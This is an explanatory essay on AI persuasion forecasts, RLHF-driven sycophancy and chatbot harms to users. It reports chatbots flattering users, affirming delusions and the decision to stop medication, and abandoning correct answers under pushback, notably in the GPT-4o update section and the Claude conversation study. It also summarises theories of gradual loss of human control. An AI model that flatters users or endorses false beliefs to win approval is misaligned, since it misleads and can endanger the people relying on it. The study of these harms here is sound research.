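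Propagandists were never short of writers either. By September 2016, the operation that included the Internet Research Agency had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million, according to American prosecutors. It employed hundreds of people, yet its posts made up only about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds. A language model could have written the same posts for a few dollars, but they would have reached no more readers.

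People who control a popular chatbot are in a different position, because their users come to them. An effect of one point in eight weeks is tiny for a researcher but could be large for a company. If half of an electorate used a slanted chatbot and it moved their votes by one point, each candidate's overall share would shift by half a point and the margin between two candidates by a full point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.9 points in 2024. Votes are probably harder to move than opinions about an economic policy, and there is no evidence that any company has done this. But Jonathan Zittrain described the same danger in 2014, when he wrote about a notice that Facebook could show to one party's supporters.

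### How the forecasts did

In the table below, a forecast is right if the event happened by the date given, or has happened since if no date was given. It is early if the event happened later than expected, and wrong if the date has passed and the event still has not happened. It is untestable if no available evidence could contradict it.

| Forecast | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
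| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | AI makes propaganda cheaper and available to more people within five years | Right, just in time | ChatGPT appeared three months before the deadline |
| The same | AI attacks will be finely targeted and especially effective | Wrong on elections by 2023 | Known operations reached few people, and personal targeting adds little |
| The same | AI may undermine truthful debate in democracies | Untestable | No measure, and "may" allows any result |
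| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | People will misuse such models for fake news and spam | Early | Little known misuse of GPT-2, much more of its successors |
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | Slow progress in persuasion tools | Wrong | AI beat champion debaters within six years |
| The same | A moderate decline in collective reasoning | Untestable so far | Nobody measured it before and after |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | AI propaganda pervades politics by 2024 and divides the internet by 2026 | Wrong | Neither happened on anything like that scale |
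| Barnes, 2021 | Personal interaction time limits persuasion | Right | Long conversations work, but few people have them with campaigns |
| The same | Chances of 15, 30 and 30 percent for three systems | Untestable so far | They depend on when AI masters long-term planning |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 | Cheaper influence operations and new groups running them | Right | OpenAI found states and a commercial firm using its models |
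| The same | Operations become harder to detect | Unclear | Nobody can count the ones that investigators missed |

The fear of messages tailored to each voter goes back to Cambridge Analytica, and Brundage and colleagues held their workshop while the firm was boasting about its work for Trump. According to Simon, the largest experiments on AI persuasion found that tailoring answers to people's attitudes and backgrounds did little, while giving people more facts worked much better. Knowing a lot about each voter therefore helps a propagandist less than most people assumed.

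Detection has become easier in one way that Goldstein and his co-authors only partly allowed for. When a propagandist uses a commercial model, the company that runs it has a record of every request. OpenAI used such records to find operations that an outside observer might have missed. Propagandists can avoid leaving these records by downloading a model and running it privately.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story predicted a rise in AI propaganda. "I think I basically missed this," he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thought it had happened, but on a smaller scale than he had feared. Scott Alexander praised the story's accuracy in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* but also listed its prediction about propaganda among its few errors.

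Kokotajlo is less sure why he was wrong. In 2021 large technology companies were removing more and more political content, and he expected conservatives to respond by building a separate internet. Instead Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies cut back their moderation. Kokotajlo also told Collier that the effect of AI propaganda might be negligible, or might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Both are possible, but people would have noticed if the internet had split into four territories, as he also predicted.

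His story was much more accurate about the technology itself. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026, and the actual number was higher. He could reason step by step from what language models could already do to what their makers would build next. Public opinion depends on many people who react to one another, and he had no comparable way to predict what they would do.

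### Did the field learn from 2016 or overcorrect?

The dates suggest that existential-risk researchers had learned something. Before 2016 they had published almost nothing about online persuasion. They held a workshop within three months of that year's election, and their first report came out before anyone could use a language model to run a propaganda campaign. The warnings also had practical effects. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 began a long argument about when to publish powerful models, and the company later hired people to look for propagandists among its users.

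The warnings may have prevented the flood. Safeguards probably stopped some amateurs, as GPT-5.2's refusals suggest, but they don't explain well why governments failed, since governments could use downloadable models with no such limits. The propagandists in OpenAI's reports also generated plenty of text, but they failed because hardly anyone read it.

The argument that forecasters overcorrected rests on how closely their forecasts resemble the scandals of 2016. Nearly all of them feature foreign trolls, fake accounts, targeted ads and false news, with AI making these cheaper and more effective. Good evidence already suggested that such efforts might have little effect. In 2017 Joshua Kalla, later a co-author of the eight-week chatbot study, and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and other campaign contact in American general elections. Their best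 estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. A forecaster who started from that figure would have asked how AI could influence voters who ignore campaigns before asking how well it could write.

Barnes did start there, which is why her forecast has held up best. She rated the danger well below that of AI systems with the wrong goals, and asked for more evidence than usual because public worry about social media made the subject easy to exaggerate. Kokotajlo had been similarly moderate in 2020. The charge of overcorrection fits his 2021 story and, to some extent, the 2018 report, but not the field as a whole.

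Part of the difference comes from the form of the forecasts. A storyteller has to choose one outcome at each step, and choosing the more dramatic one several times in a row can produce a future very different from the one a list of probabilities would suggest. As with the scenario of a run on British banks, each step can be plausible and the whole sequence still unlikely. Kokotajlo knew this but thought such stories useful because writing one forces the author to notice gaps. They are also much easier to remember than a table of odds, so readers may have come away more alarmed than the author was. In a comment soon after ChatGPT's release, he said he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda and wasn't sure why.

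Overcorrection also took few resources. The field devoted a few reports and workshops to AI propaganda, while most of its money for AI went to other risks. Even a one-in-ten chance of what Kokotajlo described would have justified that much work. The same reasoning would have justified spending a few months studying social media feeds in 2013.

It is also too soon to dismiss the danger. AI first clearly outperformed expert persuaders in experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, so the 2024 elections were a test of weaker systems. The same researchers cite recent reports that campaigns and covert operations have begun to hold two-way conversations with voters. If people start asking their own AI assistants how to vote, they will give those assistants the attention that campaigns have struggled to get.

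Researchers making forecasts in 2018 had corrected the most obvious omission of the years before 2016, but they still looked for an attacker, much as the field's earlier surveys had focused on hazards. They set aside the harm that companies might do while giving customers what they wanted.

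## Everyday chatbot use and gradual AI harms: who saw them coming

Chatbots can harm their users even when no propagandist or other attacker is involved. For example, a woman asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot takes her side, she clicks the thumbs-up button, and the company uses her click to train its next model. This resembles how social media feeds are optimized for engagement, and AI-safety researchers had described the underlying problem before most people had used a chatbot.

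### How training on approval produces flattery

Engineers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Engineers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from it. This step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

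If the people comparing answers slightly favor ones that agree with them, the reward model will give extra points for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training enlarges such a bias. In their idealized account, the chance that the finished chatbot gives a particular answer is proportional to

chance before RLHF × e^(pressure × reward)

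"Pressure" is how hard the engineers push the chatbot toward high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief that the model would endorse 30 percent of the time before RLHF, and the people comparing answers prefer agreement to correction 55 percent of the time (both numbers are invented). Under the usual formula for learning rewards from comparisons, agreement scores about 0.2 points higher than correction, which is ln(55/45).

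| Pressure | Chance that the chatbot endorses the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. A model that endorsed the belief only 1 percent of the time at the start would reach just 7 percent at the highest pressure. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In this example the penalty would be the same 0.2 points.

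The bias toward agreement varies widely between collections of real comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. In two, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In the third, the gap was 1.5 points. People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a problem. But when users made false moral claims, the gap was 23 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on competing answers, and slightly negative in a collection designed to represent diverse values in five countries. A company can therefore reduce the bias by changing which people it asks to compare answers and how it asks them.

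The same study found a source of sycophancy unrelated to raters. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. This matters because companies increasingly give their chatbots a memory of past conversations.

Some sycophancy also appears before RLHF. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted toward an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. After later training, models also gave up correct answers when the user objected. A company that stopped training on human approval would still have the sycophancy that comes from pretraining.

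### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

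The arrangement is similar to a feed's scoring formula. OpenAI's staff chose how much weight to give each of several signals when training the model, and one of those signals now recorded what users liked at that moment.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

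Other users noticed the change within days. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. In one widely shared exchange, a user planned to sell excrement on a stick as a novelty gift, and ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and suggested investing $30,000. In another, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication.

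On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days later, it acknowledged that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which "wasn't a primary focus" a year earlier.

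OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because the flattery was absurd and easy to show in screenshots. Milder flattery is harder to catch, and it was already common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum that judges personal disputes, all of which had ended with members deciding that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

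They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. After eight exchanges, those who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, which explains why OpenAI's trial users gave no warning. The experiment measured intentions after one conversation, so it can't show how many friendships suffer.

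When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing a companion that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### Emotional reliance, delusion and self-harm

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), published when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

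| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first two rows count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users. The company also warned that rare conditions are hard to count. If 0.02 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania and the software wrongly flagged another 0.05 percent, the reported figure would be 0.07 percent.

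OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The company defined "unsatisfactory" itself, and the clinicians who checked the answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

A second company, Anthropic, measured what its chatbot did as well as how its users felt. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's belief that his family and the intelligence services were conspiring against him. In some conversations, Claude wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and specified how many hours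 to wait before replying.

The researchers usually could not tell what happened after a conversation, but some users came back to describe it. About one conversation in 2,100 contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate could be higher, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no reason to tell it so. It could also be lower, because another version of Claude classified the conversations, though its ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers.

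Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm, which matches what Cheng's team found in an experiment. A company training on those ratings would therefore reward the behavior.

Heavy chatbot use is associated with worse outcomes, but it is unclear which causes which. In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The New York Times reported that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

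Doctors' records provide individual cases instead of averages. A team led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 181 relevant notes, Futurism reported. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made an illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes dated from September 2022 to June 2025, according to PsyPost, so the search covered months before ChatGPT existed and years when few patients used it. It also missed any chatbot use that a doctor or nurse hadn't written down.

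*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee. Reviewers identified 28 patients with what they called AI psychosis. Seventeen were in their first episode, and in 18 the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing condition. Most cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model may have contributed, but the number of ChatGPT users also grew enormously after its release.

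The most troubling reports concern people with no history of mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians and spent time in a psychiatric ward, but seven months after his discharge he was well and working full time.

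A single case cannot show that he would have stayed healthy without ChatGPT. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a RAND finding that 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21 ask AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at those ages, so many first episodes will coincide with chatbot use by chance. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual.

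The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* compares these cases with delusions that people built around earlier media. Patients have long believed that the radio or television was talking about them. The comparison is a useful check on alarm, but chatbots, unlike radio and television, can answer a user's questions and agree with his delusions.

On the evidence so far, chatbots have probably worsened some people's delusions. We don't know whether they often cause illness in healthy people, and nobody has good figures on self-harm. American courts may produce some of the missing evidence, since OpenAI has reported that a court combined a number of mental health cases over ChatGPT into one California proceeding.

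### Who predicted the effects on users

Safety researchers foresaw that AI systems would flatter their users. In a 2021 essay, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. She argued that training on human approval might produce AI systems like this, and that their trainers would struggle to tell them from honest ones. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic began measuring the behavior and found that larger models were more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them.

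In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from three companies. One version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user objected to its answer. A user's tentative wrong guess lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 27 percent. From 15,000 human comparisons, they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Researchers had thus documented sycophancy and a likely cause of it eighteen months before the GPT-4o update.

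"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" treated sycophancy as a problem of truthfulness. Its tests used mathematics, trivia, arguments and poems attributed to the wrong poet. The researchers worried that people could not supervise powerful systems that had learned to please them, and they did not test how flattery affected a person asking about a marriage or an illness. Two of them, Mrinank Sharma and David Duvenaud, turned to users' lives within about two years, when they worked on the 2026 analysis of Claude conversations.

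A few people in the field had come closer to recognizing these harms. Beth Barnes's 2021 forecast included an AI companion as influential as a partner, though she was concerned with what it might make people believe. In January 2023 an engineer described on LessWrong how he had fallen in love with a chatbot character within days, despite knowing how such software worked. He drew a lesson typical of the forum, that a real superintelligence could have talked him into releasing it. The post was also an early account of emotional dependence, published seven months before the best-known psychiatric warning.

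Outsiders were more direct about the harm to users. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in 1976 that brief use of such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist, wrote at length in 2011 about people who preferred the company of machines. In August 2023 Østergaard predicted that chatbots would worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, he reasoned that the conversations seem realistic and that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia.

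Sycophancy was not among those reasons, but it has since become the leading explanation, including for Østergaard. Safety researchers knew that chatbots would agree with almost anything, and Østergaard, as a psychiatrist, knew who would be most at risk. If they had worked together in 2023, they could have tested how chatbots responded to delusional users before the GPT-4o update. The field had still done better than with social media feeds, where it had described neither the mechanism nor the victims. But prediction was not the only thing missing, since OpenAI launched the update without testing for a fault that its own staff had discussed.

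### Theories of slow harm

Most disaster scenarios in existential-risk research happen suddenly. Since 2019, several researchers in the field have argued that AI could ruin humanity's prospects through a long series of ordinary decisions, which would make harms like sycophancy part of their subject.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, published the essay "What Failure Looks Like" in March 2019. In the first half, he argues that AI makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure, such as persuading someone, and helps less with goals they can't, such as helping that person find out what is true. Companies, governments and voters therefore pursue measurable substitutes, such as reported satisfaction instead of a good life, or fewer reported crimes instead of safety. At first they notice the gap and correct it. Eventually the economy becomes so complicated that they need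 AI to understand it, but that AI also pursues substitutes, and humanity gradually loses the ability to choose its direction.

The GPT-4o update fit the first part of this story on a small scale, because approval rose while the quality of advice fell. It counts against the second part, because users complained and OpenAI began to reverse the change after four days. Christiano's theory would gain support if corrections took longer each time, or if the people responsible could no longer tell that anything was wrong without asking the system at fault. The main objection is that societies have always used bad measures and often fix them. For example, when schools teach to the test, parents complain and somebody changes the test. Christiano has to show that AI will weaken such complaints faster than it helps people investigate them.

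In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh called the risk of slow AI catastrophe "accumulative", as distinct from "decisive" risk, which ends in one overwhelming event such as a superintelligent machine seizing power. Accumulative risk applies the idea of a risk factor to AI. Manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down.

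Her theory depends on harms multiplying each other. Suppose that distrust and unemployment would each delay recovery from a cyberattack by one day on their own, but by ten days together. Nobody has yet produced evidence of this kind of effect for AI. The main objection to her theory, as to Bak-Coleman's lake analogy, is that nobody has found such a threshold in a society.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes. This can happen without anyone building an AI that turns against people, as each company replaces staff because its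 competitors do, and each government draws more of its revenue from AI and less from wages.

Evidence for this theory would include a steady fall in labor's share of income caused by AI, along with governments becoming less responsive to voters as they relied less on voters' taxes. Critics most often reply that people would still own the machines and have the vote, and that AI systems loyal to their users could warn them and act for them. Kulveit's group can answer that owners who insist on human judgment will lose to rivals who don't. Whether that is true depends on how strong competition is and whether governments restrain it, so the theory is hard to test in advance.

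Sharma and colleagues, whose 2026 study shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a link between that paper's concerns and everyday AI use. They expect that before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win while expressing values that their human members don't really hold, important work could drift away from human values even though people still do it. This seems rare at present, based on the study's data. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of the conversations, and fewer than 1 percent of those software conversations had even moderate potential for such harm.

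Other recent work focuses on knowledge. In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to take over more of the work of scientists, journalists, teachers and archivists. People may then lose the skill to check these systems (deskilling), and shared knowledge may slowly depart from human standards of evidence ("epistemic drift"). The paper cites an estimate that AI already writes at least part of about 9 percent of American news articles. It calls for systems whose claims others can trace and test, and for protected "knowledge sanctuaries" where people keep up their own abilities.

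Researchers could look for deskilling by testing, for example, whether doctors who had used AI for two years diagnosed worse without it than colleagues who had never used it. To look for drift, they could plant harmless errors in reference works and measure whether corrections became slower as AI wrote more of the text. But losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma's team points out that few people can still navigate by the stars, and satellite navigation has left them better able to get where they want to go.

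These ideas have reached the field's teaching material. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) list "epistemic erosion" among accumulative risks, next to mass unemployment and concentration of power. They define it as growing difficulty in telling truth from fiction as AI produces more content, and say that sustained AI disinformation might cause democratic institutions to fail. The elections of 2024 and 2026 gave that claim little support. Election results can't test the separate claim that flattery or lost skills cause epistemic erosion.

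### First and second contact

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, cofounders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They described social media feeds as humanity's first contact with AI, and the new systems that write, draw and converse as its second. They thought humanity lost the first encounter because companies competed for attention. They predicted companies would next compete for intimacy, since the chatbot that knew a person best would be the hardest to leave. This was one of the better forecasts, as emotional reliance on chatbots became a public issue about two years later.

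Chatbots resemble social media feeds most closely in their training signal. Feeds learn from clicks and replies, the updated GPT-4o learned partly from thumbs-up clicks, and in both cases people's immediate reactions stand in for what is good for them. Access to evidence is also similar. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the largest studies of chatbot users because they hold the conversations, just as Facebook holds the records of its feeds. Serious harm again seems to fall on a small minority of users, so it is hard to see in an average.

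The comparison between feeds and chatbots is weaker on who gets hurt. Wiblin's point that feeds mostly harm people other than the user applies less to chatbots. Bad advice harms the user first, so she has a reason to switch once she notices. But Cheng's participants didn't notice, and the other person in their quarrels was harmed too. The delusions also differ, as *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* connects feeds mainly with the belief that someone is watching, and chatbots with the belief that the machine has intentions or is sending personal messages.

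The comparison with social media fails for the wider effects on politics. Politicians and publishers may adapt their posts to a feed, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no audience to write for. Chatbots are also easier to fix. OpenAI changed its model's behavior overnight by editing its instructions, whereas Facebook has to work with what billions of people post. But because one company controls the model, a bad update can reach hundreds of millions of users in two days.

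Chatbots and social media are becoming more alike in how they make money. ChatGPT's revenue first came from subscriptions rather than ads, but OpenAI began testing ads in it in early 2026, which gives the company a reason to lengthen conversations.

Harris and Raskin's claim that humanity lost the first contact goes further than the experiments on social media feeds can support. Østergaard makes a narrower comparison in Aarhus University's announcement. Social media spread around the world for about 20 years before governments began to regulate its effects on young people's mental health, and he sees the same thing happening with chatbots. His comparison rests on the observation that companies still decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough, and it doesn't require a theory of civilizational decline.

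### Money and staff

Work on chatbots' effects on ordinary users appears to receive a small share of funding, but the available figures are incomplete because funders rarely report such work as a separate category.

| Organization | For the effects of AI on people and society | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $2 million in grants on AI and mental health (late 2025) | $10 million in grants on controlling superhuman AI (2023) |
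| British government's AI institute | £8.5 million for "systemic" safety (2024) | £15 million for a project on AI alignment, with partners (2025) |
| Anthropic | Nine people on its societal impacts team (late 2025) | More than 2,000 employees |

Some of these comparisons are generous. The British "systemic" grants also covered deepfakes and critical infrastructure. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. One of them, on models that exploit their human overseers' mistakes, is close to sycophancy, but the list concerned how models behave rather than how they affect users' lives.

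A small share can be right, for much the same reasons that Kokotajlo gave for putting AI safety ahead of social media feeds, and the companies can afford to study their own customers. The timing of their work is less reassuring. OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until the autumn of 2024, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, after the GPT-4o affair and the first lawsuits over users' suicides. Facebook also made many of its changes after a scandal.

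Leading laboratories, too, still test mainly for sudden disasters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six dangers, including a gradual loss of control. Company safety tests typically cover three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. A gradual loss of control is harder to test for because no single model or conversation causes it.

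Still, there are signs that the companies are learning. Anthropic's researchers published unflattering findings about their own product, and while user profiles were still spreading, Meta's researchers measured how much they increase sycophancy. Meta's finding also suggests a practical way to tell whether the companies have changed, which is to see whether they check each new memory feature for inappropriate agreement before releasing it or only after users post screenshots of the problem.
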